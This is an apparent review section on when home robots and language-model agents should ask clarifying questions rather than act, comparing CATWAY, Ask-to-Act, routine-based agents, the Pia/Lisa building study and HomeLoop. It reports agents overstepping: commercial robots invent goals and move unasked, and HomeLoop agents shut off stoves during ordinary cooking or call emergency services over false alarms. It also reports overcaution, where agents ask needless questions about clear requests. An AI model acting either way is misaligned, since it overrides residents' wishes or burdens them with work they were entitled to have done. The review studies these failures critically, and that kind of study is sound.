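CATWAY uses eleven replies from a language model for each decision. In ten of them, the model says which condition applies to the request, and in the other it rates the request's ambiguity, infeasibility and risk from 0 to 1. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model that Derner fitted to 432 labelled household requests, combines the counts of the ten answers with the ratings to produce four probabilities.

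The ratings are there because the votes alone can make a robot ask about everything. The ten answers were unanimous for 74% to 98% of the requests used for fitting, depending on the model. But ten votes for "clear" don't prove that a request is clear, so the vote-only version adds a small number, ν, to the count for each condition. After a unanimous vote, "clear" has a probability of (10 + ν) / (10 + 4ν) and each of the others has ν / (10 + 4ν). With the prices above, the robot executes the request only if

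10 + ν > (5 + 2 + 18) × ν

or ν < 5/12, about 0.417. The weights 5, 2 and 18 are the extra costs of executing instead of asking under the other three conditions.

For one model, Gemma 4 without a reasoning step, the fitted ν was 0.447, just above the limit, so the vote-only robot never executed a clear request. This caution did little harm in the household test, because 38 of the model's 199 unanimous "clear" votes were wrong. But Derner also tested a factory cell and a delivery robot, where all 42 such votes were right and each led to an unnecessary question. A slightly lower ν would have prevented this. When the ratings are included, these cases don't all depend on a single fitted number.

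### CATWAY's household results

The household test had 441 requests, of which 183 were clear. Derner used three small models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B), each with and without a short reasoning step. The table shows the average loss per request across these six configurations.

| | Average loss | Model replies per decision |
|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 0.28 | 11 |
| CATWAY-Lite, without the ten votes | 0.33 | 2 |
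| Conformal rule, similar to KnowNo | 0.40 | 10 |
| Model told the prices | 0.57 | 1 |
| Model writes a plan directly | 0.82 | 1 |
| Model picks execute, ask or refuse | 0.83 | 1 |

With this mix of requests, a robot that always asks would lose an average of (183 × 1 + 87 × 0 + 75 × 1 + 96 × 2) / 441 = 1.02 per request. The two simplest approaches do only a little better, while CATWAY reduces that loss by nearly three quarters.

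CATWAY still asks questions often. It executed 72% of the clear requests, compared with 92% for the model that just picked an action. If the other 28% all led to questions, those questions account for about 0.12 of its 0.28 loss. In a real home, where most requests are probably clear, a robot that asked about more than a quarter of them would soon annoy the people living there.

CATWAY executed none of the 142 unsafe requests, of which 96 were household requests and 46 came from the factory and delivery settings. The conformal rule also executed none, and the model that just picked an action executed only one in 852 decisions (142 requests in each of six configurations). The methods therefore barely differ on unsafe requests, and CATWAY's lower loss comes from making fewer small mistakes.

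The comparison with the last three rows is also uneven, since those methods had no labelled examples. The conformal rule used the same 432 examples as CATWAY, and CATWAY's lead over it was statistically significant for only two of the six configurations. The two were level in the factory and delivery settings. Derner chose CATWAY from 120 variants using only the fitting data, but listed the variants after seeing test results, which could have favoured CATWAY.

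The experiments used only text. The robot's plans never ran, even in simulation, and scripted replies stood in for people's answers. Larger models may need less help, because telling a model the penalties worked much better for some models than for others. CATWAY also doesn't use the person's earlier actions. Its penalties for mistakes could be combined with a posterior from inverse planning, but Derner didn't test that.

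### Learning which questions to ask

A robot that decides to ask still needs a good question. In *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to ask good questions in a task called Ask-to-Act. A person says "Bring the cup and place it on the coffee table" but has a particular green cup in mind. The simulated home may contain several red, white and green cups, and the agent must find them with its camera. It can ask yes-or-no questions about an object's appearance, location or size, such as "Is it on the kitchen counter?"

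The agent is a small model with half a billion parameters that takes in images and text. It learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward at each step made up of five parts:

reward = success + subgoals reached + useful questions − questions over budget − a small charge for time

Deciding which questions are useful is the difficult part. Another language model, Llama 3, received the full layout of the home and the identity of the right cup, and worked out in advance which sequences of questions would identify it. If four cups of different colours are on the same table, asking about the colour earns a reward and asking about the table doesn't. By default, the question budget is the smallest number of questions that can identify the right object.

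The table gives success rates as percentages, and "questions" is the number of questions asked divided by the minimum. The harder tasks need more questions than the training tasks.

| | Success, new homes | Questions | Success, harder tasks | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, text description of the whole home | 96.2 | 2.3 | 94.7 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4o, text description of what it has seen | 61.8 | 3.2 | 49.2 | 2.2 |
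| GPT-4o, camera images | 25.2 | 1.9 | 19.8 | 1.1 |
| Small model, imitating examples | 48.2 | 1.5 | 34.1 | 0.8 |
| Small model, reinforcement learning | 89.8 | 2.6 | 65.2 | 2.5 |

Among the agents that had to explore, the one trained by reinforcement learning beat the next best by 28 points in new homes and 16 on the harder tasks. The paper's abstract gives the margin as 19.1 to 40.3%, which doesn't match these figures. The reward for useful questions was essential. An agent rewarded only for subgoals succeeded in 34.9% of tasks in new homes and asked even more questions, 3.8 times the minimum.

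The trained agent was better at asking relevant questions than at limiting how many it asked. Despite the penalty, it asked about two and a half times as many as necessary. Ramrakhya and colleagues also report a score that gives less credit for a success with too many or too few questions. On the harder tasks, the trained agent scored 32.4 and GPT-4o with a partial text description scored 32.2. The trained agent succeeded more often, but its extra questions cancelled almost all of that advantage. Agents trained with larger budgets succeeded more often and asked more questions.

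Every Ask-to-Act task needs at least one question, so the agent never has to decide whether to ask at all. It also can't infer the answer, because nothing the person does reveals which cup she wants. Agents trained without the option of asking did about as well as chance.

### Using routines instead of questions

People who live together rarely have to ask each other clarifying questions, because they know each other's habits. Fu and Sridharan (2026), in *Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent*, built an agent that uses a person's past requests in a similar way.

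The agent first discards impossible objects. It then scores the rest on how well they suit the current activity, how recently the person used them, and how closely they match the person's habits. Habits carry the most weight. The agent stores them as properties of objects, so it considers someone who often eats peaches likely to want an apricot too. The agent acts if the leading object scores at least 25% higher than the runner-up, and asks otherwise.

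In one worked example, a person says "Please put that fruit on the table" when an apple and a banana are within reach. Of her 98 earlier requests to put something somewhere, 31 involved things with a soft interior and eight involved crisp ones. The banana scores 0.55 and the apple 0.30, so the agent takes the banana without asking.

Five people described their household routines, and the researchers turned each description into ten sessions of 16 requests. They then replaced the names of objects with increasingly vague words: "fruit", "food", "object" and finally "it". For each session, the agent's history was the same person's nine other sessions. GPT-5.1 received the same history under two conditions. In one it had to choose an object, and in the other it could ask instead. The table gives averages over the four levels of vagueness, as percentages of requests.

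| | Right when forbidden to ask | Right when allowed to ask | Asked | Wrong when allowed to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine-based agent | 62.7 | 53.2 | 26.6 | 20.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 30.9 | 19.9 | 46.2 | 33.9 |
| GPT-5.1, impossible objects removed | 35.9 | 22.7 | 46.1 | 31.2 |

The routine-based agent was right about twice as often as GPT-5.1 and asked much less. But Fu and Sridharan count a question as a failure, which is why permission to ask appears to make every method worse. If each question had led to the right object, the routine-based agent would have succeeded with 80% of requests and GPT-5.1 with 66% or 69%. That gap is much smaller, although GPT-5.1's users would have answered far more questions.

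The same figures can be used to estimate when the agent asks too little. Suppose each question has a penalty of 1 and resolves the ambiguity, and choosing a wrong object has a penalty of W. The agent's average penalty per request is 0.266 + 0.202W, compared with 1 for a robot that always asks. The agent does better only if W is below about 3.6, so at the penalty of 5 that CATWAY assigns to executing an ambiguous request, it would be better to ask every time. This comparison favours always asking more than use in a home would, because it includes only ambiguous requests. But it shows that a fixed 25% lead isn't a sensible threshold for every kind of mistake.

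Habits can also mislead the agent. When the researchers gave it another person's history, its success rate without questions fell from 62.7% to 16.0%, below the 26.4% it reached with no personal history. A robot in a shared kitchen therefore has to know who is speaking before it uses anyone's routine. Real histories would probably help less than those in the study, because the researchers designed the sessions so that each person's habits were consistent and different from everyone else's.

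### The case for asking, and against asking every time

*CIRRA* (October 2026) requires the agent to ask about any missing action or place, even when the answer seems obvious, which is the opposite of using routines.

CIRRA mainly fits new requests into a task already under way. Its text-based test has 120 episodes, 21 of which call for a clarifying question. With an 8-billion-parameter language model, CIRRA chose the right response in 74.2% of all 120 episodes. Most of its 31 errors ended in a question rather than a wrong action, so it must have asked needlessly in at least 16 of the other 99 episodes. The language model had usually misinterpreted the request. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the share of right responses rose to 91.6%, so some unnecessary questions come from poor understanding and should become rarer as models improve.

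A fixed rule for asking, like CIRRA's, leads to some needless questions, but there is a good argument for it as a safeguard. A robot that calculates whether to ask relies on the same model of the person that it uses to guess. In the household with the boiling-water tap, where the kettle is mostly used to carry water to vases, the robot believes that the mug is right with probability 0.89, expects to lose 0.55 by handing it over, and doesn't ask. The true probability is 0.11, so the real expected loss is 0.89 × 5 = 4.45. The robot's wrong model of the person led it to guess badly and also to calculate that it didn't need to ask. A fixed rule doesn't depend on that model. It makes most sense where a mistake is serious or hard to undo, or where the robot barely knows the person.

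One argument against constant questions is the effort of answering them. Ivanova and colleagues cite research in which requests for clarification made up about 4% of spontaneous conversation and 11% of exchanges in which one person follows another's instructions. People evidently get by with few questions even in the second case. Fu and Sridharan point out that answering many questions is a mental burden. That burden would probably be greatest for someone who needs help because she is tired, ill or busy. If she has to specify every cup, she may find it easier to fetch the cup herself. She may also start saying yes without reading the questions, and then her answers no longer protect her from mistakes.

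Asking is more worthwhile if the robot remembers the answers. In the earlier example of two equally likely mugs, guessing loses 0.25 each morning and a question carries a penalty of 1, so asking isn't worthwhile for a single cup of tea. But if the person's preference lasts and the robot remembers it, then by the fifth morning asking once has a lower total penalty than guessing every time. AmbiK excludes such memories, and CATWAY scores each request separately. Fu and Sridharan's agent adds every resolved request to the person's history, but ignores that future benefit when deciding whether to ask.

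## Build What I Mean: when the usual guess about a speaker is wrong

One speaker may leave out a colour because the listener can work it out, and another because she didn't think to mention it. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, March 2026) tests whether language models can learn which kind of speaker they are dealing with. The task involves coloured blocks rather than housework, but it isolates a failure that matters at home, where an inference that is reasonable in general can be wrong for a particular person.

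### Pia and Lisa

The model plays a builder who places blocks on a grid. It follows 20 requests from one speaker, Pia, and 20 from another, Lisa, in either order. Eight of each speaker's requests are complete, and the other 12 leave out a colour or the number of blocks. The usual inference is that the missing detail matches the part just built.

Pia leaves something out only when this inference gives the right answer. With Lisa, the inference is right for only four of the 12 incomplete requests, though what she does say is always accurate. After every attempt, the program shows the builder the structure the speaker had in mind, so the builder can learn how the speakers differ.

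In one request, for example, the speaker asks for a green block on top of an existing green one and continues, "Then stack 3 blocks immediately to the left of these." If the speaker is Pia, the three blocks should be green, but when Lisa said it, she wanted another colour, and a builder who used green got it wrong.

People do make such omissions. In an earlier collection of conversations from the game Minecraft, one player asked for a block floating above a purple one without saying what colour the floating block should be. The builder made it purple, and the first player replied, "my bad, the floating block should be red".

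Lisa's four predictable omissions are there because of a pilot for the original, human version of the task, which Mayn (2026) describes in *The Dynamics of Pragmatics*. In that pilot, the usual inference failed for every one of Lisa's incomplete requests, and some participants decided that she was being uncooperative rather than careless.

### How sure the builders were

In the first experiment, the models couldn't ask questions. After each attempt, they rated their certainty from 1 to 4. For incomplete requests only, the table shows how often the models made the usual inference and their average certainty ratings. The percentages for Lisa cover attempts made after feedback had suggested that the inference might fail.

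| | Usual inference, Pia (%) | Usual inference, Lisa (%) | Certainty, Pia | Certainty, Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98 | 79 | 3.36 | 2.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 3.35 | 3.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.8 | 70 | 2.92 | 2.62 |

GPT-5.1 adjusted most to the speaker and Claude Opus 4.5 hardly at all. Gemini 2.5 Pro became less certain with Lisa, but if she came first, it stayed less certain with Pia too. For complete requests, all three models gave average ratings above 3.85 with both speakers, so they didn't treat Lisa as unreliable about everything.

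Bila and colleagues plot people's average ratings but don't give the numbers. They report that the gap in certainty between Lisa's complete and incomplete requests was wider for people than for any of the models. Mayn reports that the 80 human participants became more confident in the usual inference over time with Pia and less confident with Lisa, while their confidence in complete requests stayed the same. The order of the speakers also affected people, though less than it affected Gemini.

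People seldom abandoned the usual inference, even with Lisa. Excluding building mistakes, they followed it for about 94% of incomplete requests across both speakers. *Listeners Adapt to Speakers' Pragmatic Competence*, by Naszádi, Mayn and colleagues, reports the same pattern in a simpler game with coloured shapes. Its 96 participants mostly kept to the usual inference with a careless speaker but were less sure of it.

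Keeping to the usual height was sensible. When the height Lisa leaves out differs from the usual one, it is always one block taller or shorter. If those are equally common, each of the three heights is right a third of the time, so switching between them doesn't improve the odds. The usual colour is also right a third of the time, but each of the other four is right only about a sixth of the time. Trying other colours with Lisa showed that GPT-5.1 and Gemini had detected a problem, but it also lowered their chance of being right.

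A builder that took "stack 3 blocks" literally could use any colour, and if it picked one of the five at random, it would be right a fifth of the time. The usual inference from context is right more often than that, even with Lisa, but not often enough to act on if the builder can ask.

### When a question pays

The second experiment, called Build What I Mean, gave the models that option. A correct structure earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 10. The builder may ask one clarifying question per request, which costs 5 points. If the usual guess is right with probability p, then:

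guessing = 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

asking = 10 − 5 = 5

The second line assumes that the answer always leads to a correct structure. Guessing is then better only when 20p − 10 is greater than 5, that is, when p is above 0.75. CATWAY makes the same comparison between the penalty for asking a question and the expected loss from acting, except that here the units are points.

With Pia, p is 1, so guessing earns 10 points and asking a question would needlessly give up 5 of them. With Lisa, p is 4/12, and guessing loses about 3.3 points on average. The best policy is therefore to ask Lisa about every omission and never ask Pia. Over a whole session, this policy earns 200 points with Pia and 140 with Lisa.

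The next table compares the models' performance with that of three simple policies carried out with no mistakes in building. The models' scores follow from their accuracy and the number of questions they asked.

| | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures (%) | Points per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask only Lisa | 0 | 12 | 100 | 340 |
| Ask about every omission | 12 | 12 | 100 | 280 |
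| Always make the usual guess | 0 | 0 | 80 | 240 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4 | 225 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1 | 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6 | 166 |

All three models scored lower than a builder that always made the usual guess and never asked a question. Gemini asked about nearly every omission, whoever was speaking. Claude asked Lisa only slightly more often than Pia. The totals imply that each model played only four sessions, so Claude's difference is four questions, and GPT-5.1's average of 0.25 is one question in 160 requests.

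Bila and colleagues stress the unnecessary questions to Pia. Gemini lost about 59 points per session by asking them, but it lost about 115 by building incorrect structures instead of correct ones. It had asked about almost every omission before building these structures, so guessing can't explain most of the errors. Gemini may have misplaced blocks or received poor answers, since a small language model, GPT-4o mini, wrote the speakers' replies.

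A correct structure scores 20 points more than an incorrect one, and asking a question deducts 5 points. Asking therefore raises the expected score only if the answer, even if it doesn't guarantee success, makes success more likely by over 25 percentage points. Gemini had made the usual inference with Pia 88.8% of the time in the first experiment, so her answers could improve its success rate by at most about 11 percentage points, too little to justify asking.

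The ranking of the models depends on the points penalty for each question. GPT-5.1 beats Gemini here, despite getting fewer structures right, because it asked almost no questions. Gemini would have ranked higher if the penalty had been below about 4.3 points. The comparison between the two speakers is less arbitrary, because a question to Pia is wasted whatever the penalty.

### How little evidence a builder needs

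The builder doesn't know at the start which speaker is which, so it would be unfair to expect a perfect score. But learning should be quick. Suppose it begins with no idea how often the usual guess is right for a speaker. A standard estimate after n incomplete requests, of which s turned out to fit the usual guess, is

p ≈ (s + 1) / (n + 2)

The builder's estimate of how often the usual guess is right starts at 0.5, so it asks. With Pia, the guess would have been right every time, and the estimate rises to 0.67 after one request, 0.75 after two and 0.8 after three, so the builder should stop asking her after two or three questions. Gemini asked nearly 12 questions and Claude more than eight. With Lisa, the early failures would normally keep the estimate well below 0.75, so the builder would keep asking.

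The calculation uses the fact that feedback reveals the intended structure whether or not the builder has asked a question. The builder can therefore learn about the speaker without asking, and needs to ask only to get the current structure right.

### Noticing a problem without acting on it

Bila and colleagues conclude that models can detect an unreliable speaker without using that knowledge to decide when to ask. GPT-5.1 fits this description best, because it had the largest drop in certainty with Lisa yet never asked her a question.

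The gap is less clear for the other two models. Suppose the four-point scale runs evenly from a probability of 0 to 1, although a model needn't have used it that way. GPT-5.1's ratings then correspond to about 0.79 for Pia and 0.58 for Lisa. These are on opposite sides of the 0.75 threshold, so a builder that acted on them would have followed the best policy. Gemini's ratings correspond to 0.64 for Pia and 0.54 for Lisa. Both are below the threshold, so asking both speakers was consistent with its stated certainty. Its mistake was being too unsure of Pia. Claude had barely distinguished the speakers, so it had little knowledge to act on.

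The ratings and the questions also came from separate sessions. Asking a model to rate its certainty after every attempt may make it consider the speaker's reliability, and nothing in the second experiment prompted it to do so. The instructions may have discouraged questions too. They included the sentence "Only one question is allowed", which was supposed to mean one per request. GPT-5.1 may have thought it meant one for the whole session. (If so, it took an ambiguous request the wrong way, although Gemini and Claude evidently understood it.)

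Other evidence suggests that confidence can guide a model's behaviour, but at a threshold that doesn't suit the task. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 27B's confidence predicted whether it would decline to answer a question, but the model kept answering until its confidence fell below about 39%. A builder with that threshold would act on a guess with an even chance of being right, which is worth 0 points on average, although asking a question is worth 5.

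At the end of a session, the models said that Pia was easier to follow but that Lisa left out information more often. Both speakers left it out equally often; the difference was whether the builder could safely fill the gap. A model that attributes the difficulty to missing information has a reason to ask whenever something is missing, which may be why Gemini and Claude mostly did so.

It isn't clear that people would have done much better. Half of the 80 participants never asked a question. The other half asked Lisa an average of 7.4 questions each and Pia 5.5, so they distinguished between the speakers more than Claude did but were still far from the best policy of asking Lisa 12 and Pia none. The participants also had different incentives, since they lost no points for asking and, Mayn reports, knew nobody would reply. Their questions are good evidence of doubt, but they don't show how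 people would weigh losing points against the value of an answer.

The three models may not be typical either. The researchers also tried Llama-3-70B and Grok-4.1 but dropped them because they gave the top certainty rating regardless of the ambiguity. A rule that used stated certainty to decide when to ask a question would not have worked for those two models.

A direct test would have the model state, before each attempt, the probability that its guess is right, in the same session where it can ask questions. A simple program could then compare that probability with 0.75 to decide whether to ask. If GPT-5.1's score rose, that would mean its estimates were good enough and its choices about when to ask were at fault, while if Gemini's score didn't rise, that would mean its estimates were at fault.

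### Serving several people

Applying these results to a household is an extrapolation, because nobody has shown that the same models would make the same mistakes with plates and mugs. The builder served one speaker at a time, a message announced each change of speaker, and the requests used a narrow range of sentences about blocks.

If the result carries over, a home robot would need a separate estimate for each person. Suppose one parent says "lay the table" only when the usual four people are eating, while the other says it even when guests are coming. The robot could bring four plates for the first parent without asking, but it should check with the second. Both parents might usually want four plates, so the robot would need to know how reliably each one mentions exceptions, as well as what they usually want.

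Combining everyone's requests into a single estimate would hide the difference between speakers. If Pia and Lisa lived together and each made half of the incomplete requests, the usual guess would be right two thirds of the time, and a robot that used BWIM's scoring would ask both of them for clarification. If Pia made three quarters of the requests, the usual guess would be right 83% of the time. The robot would ask neither of them, and Lisa would keep getting the wrong thing because the usual guess works for Pia.

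People make this kind of adjustment in other settings. Ryskin, Kurumada and Brown-Schmidt (2019) studied listeners who heard phrases such as "the big dog" when there was only one dog. "Big" normally suggests that there is also a smaller one. After many such phrases, the listeners changed how much they inferred from the adjective. Mayn found that people took an ambiguous message more literally when they believed it came from a four-year-old rather than an adult. A robot might reasonably start with more doubt about a young child's omissions and revise its estimate as it got to know the child.

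Current household research covers parts of this problem. *LUDIUS* (2026), a test of robots in everyday social situations, checks whether a robot remembers who asked for what, and counts giving one person's item to another as a failure. A robot needs this memory to learn about individuals, but it could pass the test without noticing that one of them often leaves out important details. *PARAssist* (2026), a framework for personalised help with ambiguous requests, notes that most service robots ask when they detect an ambiguity, and that only a handful of studies use inference instead. A robot that asks everyone avoids Lisa's errors but treats Pia the way Gemini did.

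Learning would also be harder at home because people don't reveal the right answer after every request. Someone who receives the wrong mug may drink from it without comment. If the robot counts her silence as a success, its estimate for her will rise with each mistake, and it will become less likely to ask questions of the person whose requests it most often gets wrong.

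## Commercial robots and HomeLoop: actions nobody asked for

GPT-4 Turbo misinterpreted a request when it fetched a radish for someone handling soup, and a builder did the same by assuming that Lisa wanted green blocks. Some robots also act when the person has asked for nothing, or add their own goals to the person's.

### How a remark becomes a movement

In *Lost Between Mind, Model Collaboration, and Motion*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial robots: the humanoids AgiBot X2, Unitree G1 and Booster K1, and the robot dog Unitree Go2. A large language model handles each robot's conversation and can output speech, a command such as "walk one metre", or both. A translation layer matches the command to one of the robot's built-in skills, and smaller models turn the skill into motor movements. These later stages work from the language model's output rather than from what the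 person said, so if the model wrongly concludes that the person wants a hug, they cannot detect the mistake.

Someone asked the AgiBot X2, "Can you imagine a soft embrace?" Its language model replied that an embrace feels warm and safe and that it could also perform a hug, and issued the command for one. The model had interpreted the question correctly but added a goal the person hadn't mentioned. The Unitree G1 made a cruder mistake. When a person complained that its explanation was useless, the model asked whether they meant moving one metre left, and issued a walking command without waiting for an answer.

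Huang and colleagues distinguish these two errors from a third, in which the language model responds correctly but downstream software misinterprets its output. In one case, a person asked the G1 for computer code that happened to contain the name of a punch. The model wrote the code, which was not meant as a movement command, but the software treated the name as one and the robot threw the punch. Better inference about what the person wanted would have prevented the hug and the walk, but not the punch.

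| Error | What goes wrong | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Invented goal (the hug) | The model understands the words but adds a goal | 1,240 |
| Misread intention (the walk) | The model mistakes a remark for a request | 70 |
| Faulty hand-over (the punch) | A later stage misreads the model's output | 78 |

Invented goals make up 89% of the 1,388 cases, but this percentage doesn't measure how often they occur in ordinary use. The cases came from TARS, a program that generates remarks, records the robot's response, and concentrates on the kinds of remark that produce such cases. It ran 133,400 trials and replayed promising cases in new sessions. Part of the search deliberately excluded remarks related to the resulting movement, which favoured invented goals over hand-over faults.

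Nearly half of the invented goals (576) also came from a setup the researchers assembled themselves, in which Gemini Robotics-ER 2 planned for the two Unitree robots. Without that setup, the share is still 91%. Only one case came from the AgiBot X2, presumably the hug.

Over 99% of TARS's remarks triggered some action by the Go2, which reacts to almost anything by default, compared with at most 43% for the G1. The robot's assigned personality also mattered. With the same 19 actions available, the Booster K1 made no errors as "Gentle Ella" and 140 as "Alien Weirdo".

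Some invented goals did no harm only because the robot was in the wrong position to act on them. In one test of the G1, 855 of 1,783 commands failed for reasons such as the robot being told to walk while sitting.

### Leaving "nothing" off the list

In the kettle example, the person had asked for something and the robot only had to work out what. With the embrace, the robot first had to decide whether it had received a request at all. Suppose 95% of remarks call for no movement, 3% for a hug and 2% for a wave. A person who wants a hug mentions imagining an embrace with probability 0.1, one who is only chatting does so with probability 0.01, and one who wants a wave never does. Then:

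P(hug | remark) = (0.03 × 0.1) / (0.03 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.003 / 0.0125 = 0.24

The remark favours a hug over chatting by ten to one, yet the person probably doesn't want a hug. If the robot's list contains only movements, the probability of a hug becomes 1. But the typical instructions that Huang and colleagues reproduce include the option of no action, so in practice the model may be giving that option too little weight.

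This problem is more extreme in robots that never state a goal. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, tested six networks that turn camera images and a request directly into movements. In a simulated kitchen with ten possible tasks, they replaced the request with an empty line. All six networks moved the arm in every episode, and five completed an unrequested task in 30.5% to 94.0% of episodes.

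The cause is probably the training data, in which every example pairs a request with a movement. Adding the sentence "if no task is given do not move" stopped none of the networks. Further training on examples of the robot keeping still ended the unrequested tasks when the request was empty or meaningless, but not when it was impossible. Jang and colleagues argue that, before moving, a robot should explicitly represent what it is about to do and whether to start now.

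### Rescuing someone who is cooking

In *HomeLoop* (2026), ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues test whether agents leave people alone when they should. A robot operates in a simulated house with residents, cameras, sensors and appliances that it can control remotely. The 20 tasks are grouped into five families: hazards (seven tasks), requests (six), people at the door (three), falls (two) and chores (two).

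An overheating pan, a fire, someone's dinner or a faulty sensor can all set off a smoke alarm. If the resident is cooking, the agent must leave the stove on. An agent that switches it off has wrongly assumed that the resident needs rescuing.

Six models attempted every task twice. The score in the table weights each family equally. The last column counts how often each model shut off the stove or water in eight episodes with a harmless cause or a faulty sensor.

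| | Score (%) | Failed episodes (of 40) | Forbidden action | Missed action | Shut-offs, harmless alarms (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62 | 16 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 2 | 51 | 18 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 51 | 18 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 43 | 19 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 39 | 22 | 11 | 0 | 8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24 | 29 | 12 | 2 | 6 |

The most common problem in the 122 failed episodes was a wrong object or a house left in the wrong state, which occurred in 59 of them. Forbidden interventions occurred in 42 and missed interventions in 16. Excluding Gemma, the ratio of forbidden to missed interventions is 42 to 8.

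The mix of tasks explains part of this imbalance. By a rough count of the scoring rules, nine tasks forbid an emergency call or a shut-off and only five require one, so the models had nearly twice as many chances to overreact as to underreact.

The timing is harder to excuse. Astra, Gemini and Luna issued 39 of their 40 shut-off commands before looking at any images. In the cooking task, Astra had time to look first, but it switched off the stove within about half a second and identified the cook about 15 seconds later. In the overheating task, the pan doesn't catch fire until 170 seconds after the alarm. In the leak task, water escapes at 40 litres a minute, so it takes 90 seconds to reach the 60-litre limit.

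An agent can't know in advance which case it faces, though, and a stove is easy to switch back on. HomeLoop counts an interrupted dinner and a neglected fire as equal failures, but most people would accept several interrupted dinners to prevent one fire. This argument is weaker for calling the emergency services over a false alarm, which some models also did.

Looking first didn't solve the problem either. Sonnet and Qwen always took a picture before shutting anything off, but they still shut something off in more than half of the harmless cases.

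An agent can also overreact to something else and fail to carry out a request. In an additional task, the agent has to bring in a grocery delivery while a faulty smoke alarm is sounding. Astra called the emergency services in both runs and left the groceries outside. It had made the same two mistakes when the alarm and a delivery came separately, so having to handle both at once probably wasn't the cause.

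However, an agent can help by filling in a detail the user left out. When Gemma was asked "Can you water my plants?" in four other homes, it read the soil sensors, found one dry plant and one moist one, and watered the dry one.

Gemma's main weakness, by contrast, was failing to act when action was needed. In the main house it never shut off the real leak, and it made only one of the 20 emergency calls that its tasks required, which would make it a poor choice for someone who had fallen. Acting less often still gave it a higher score on hazards than Astra (64% against 43%), because several of the hazards were false alarms.

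Gemma was less restrained in ten other homes, where it made forbidden interventions in 15 of 174 episodes. It switched off the stove during cooking in seven of the eight homes where ElMallah and colleagues tried that task. The main experiment included only two runs per task, so a model's apparent caution there may partly reflect the layout of one kitchen.

### Right guesses, inventions and the effect of asking

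In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) directly count the goals a language model invents. They use planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages, in which a simulated person has two to six goals and the robot knows only some of them. The model receives the robot's incomplete list and the plan the person expects the robot to follow, and has to name all of the person's goals.

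In a second experiment, the model first wrote questions, and another language model that had been given the goals answered them. The table averages the results over five kinds of puzzle, with the same wording for the final prompt. An answer is exactly right if it lists every goal and no others.

| | Gemma, no questions | Gemma, after questions | Qwen, no questions | Qwen, after questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
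| Hidden goals found (%) | 39 | 54 | 58 | 55 |
| Answers with an invented goal (%) | 17 | 33 | 11 | 36 |
| Exactly right (%) | 18 | 24 | 29 | 24 |

Asking helped Gemma find more of the hidden goals but roughly doubled the share of its answers that included an invented goal. For Qwen, it tripled that share and brought no gain overall. The clearest benefit was in the block puzzles, where the share of exactly right answers rose from 13% to 42% for Gemma and from 19% to 27% for Qwen.

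The block puzzles allow an estimate of how many added goals were right, which these figures don't show directly. In each puzzle, the person has about four goals, and the robot knows roughly two of them. Without questions, Qwen found 44% of the missing two, or about 0.9 per puzzle, and put one invented goal in a quarter of its answers, or about 0.25 per puzzle. Roughly three quarters of its additions were therefore right, and the same calculation gives a similar result for Gemma. After questions, the share falls to between half and two thirds for both models. A third model, Mistral, put about four invented goals in 82% of its answers, so only about one in six of its additions was right.

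It seems odd that the models invented more goals when they had information from someone who knew the real ones. Part of the reason may be that the simulated person sometimes mixed false statements into correct answers. The prompts also said that goals might be missing and invited the models to add some, so the study doesn't show how often they would add goals without that invitation. But an agent at home can't rely on perfect answers either, and a person who says "I'll need the big pan later" may not want it now.

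### Literal robots make these mistakes too

One could reply that an agent that takes people literally also fails them. In *LUDIUS*, when a resident says "It's arctic here", the robot is supposed to turn on the heating, and a purely literal response fails. Current models are fairly good at inferring what residents mean. The best models from each company passed an average of about 88% of the episodes on indirect meaning and about the same share on ambiguous requests.

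Taking requests literally doesn't prevent unrequested actions either. The G1 punched because its software interpreted a word literally, and the arms in the simulated kitchen moved without any inference about a person.

This is a good argument against abandoning inference, but it doesn't justify the hug. An agent can use context to interpret a request without using it to invent one. *LUDIUS* applies a similar limit to permission. If the robot asks whether to clear a cup and the resident answers that the table will have a bit more room now, it should take only that cup. The limit is harder to apply in emergencies. In another episode, a child asks for wine that she has mistaken for juice, and the robot has to move the cup out of her reach although nobody asked it to.

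### Saying the goal aloud

A second reply is that the robot can announce what it thinks the person wants, "I'll bring the mug for your tea", and let her correct it. This takes less effort than answering a question, because she can stay silent if the guess is right. Let p be the probability that the guess is right, W the penalty for a mistake, c the share of wrong announcements that she corrects in time, and s the cost of listening. Then, if a correction settles the matter:

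expected loss = s + (1 − p) × (1 − c) × W

For the kettle, with p = 0.89 and W = 5, the expected loss without an announcement is 0.55. Catching half of the wrong announcements would change this to 0.275 + s, so announcing is worthwhile when s is below 0.275.

The gain is larger in the home with the boiling-water tap, where announcements would reduce the real loss from 4.45 to about 2.2 plus s. An announcement protects her even when the robot has no doubts and wouldn't ask, as long as the robot always makes one.

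Everything then depends on c, and the evidence on whether people notice is mixed. The most encouraging result is in *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback* (Mullen, Mosier and colleagues, 2021). People steered a robot arm with a joystick while doing another task. A headset displayed the robot's likeliest guesses at their goal, and a wristband squeezed and vibrated when the robot needed guidance. With both devices, people taught the robot more efficiently and spent less time on it than with either alone. But these people were already steering the robot, and they could see its other guesses as well as its best one.

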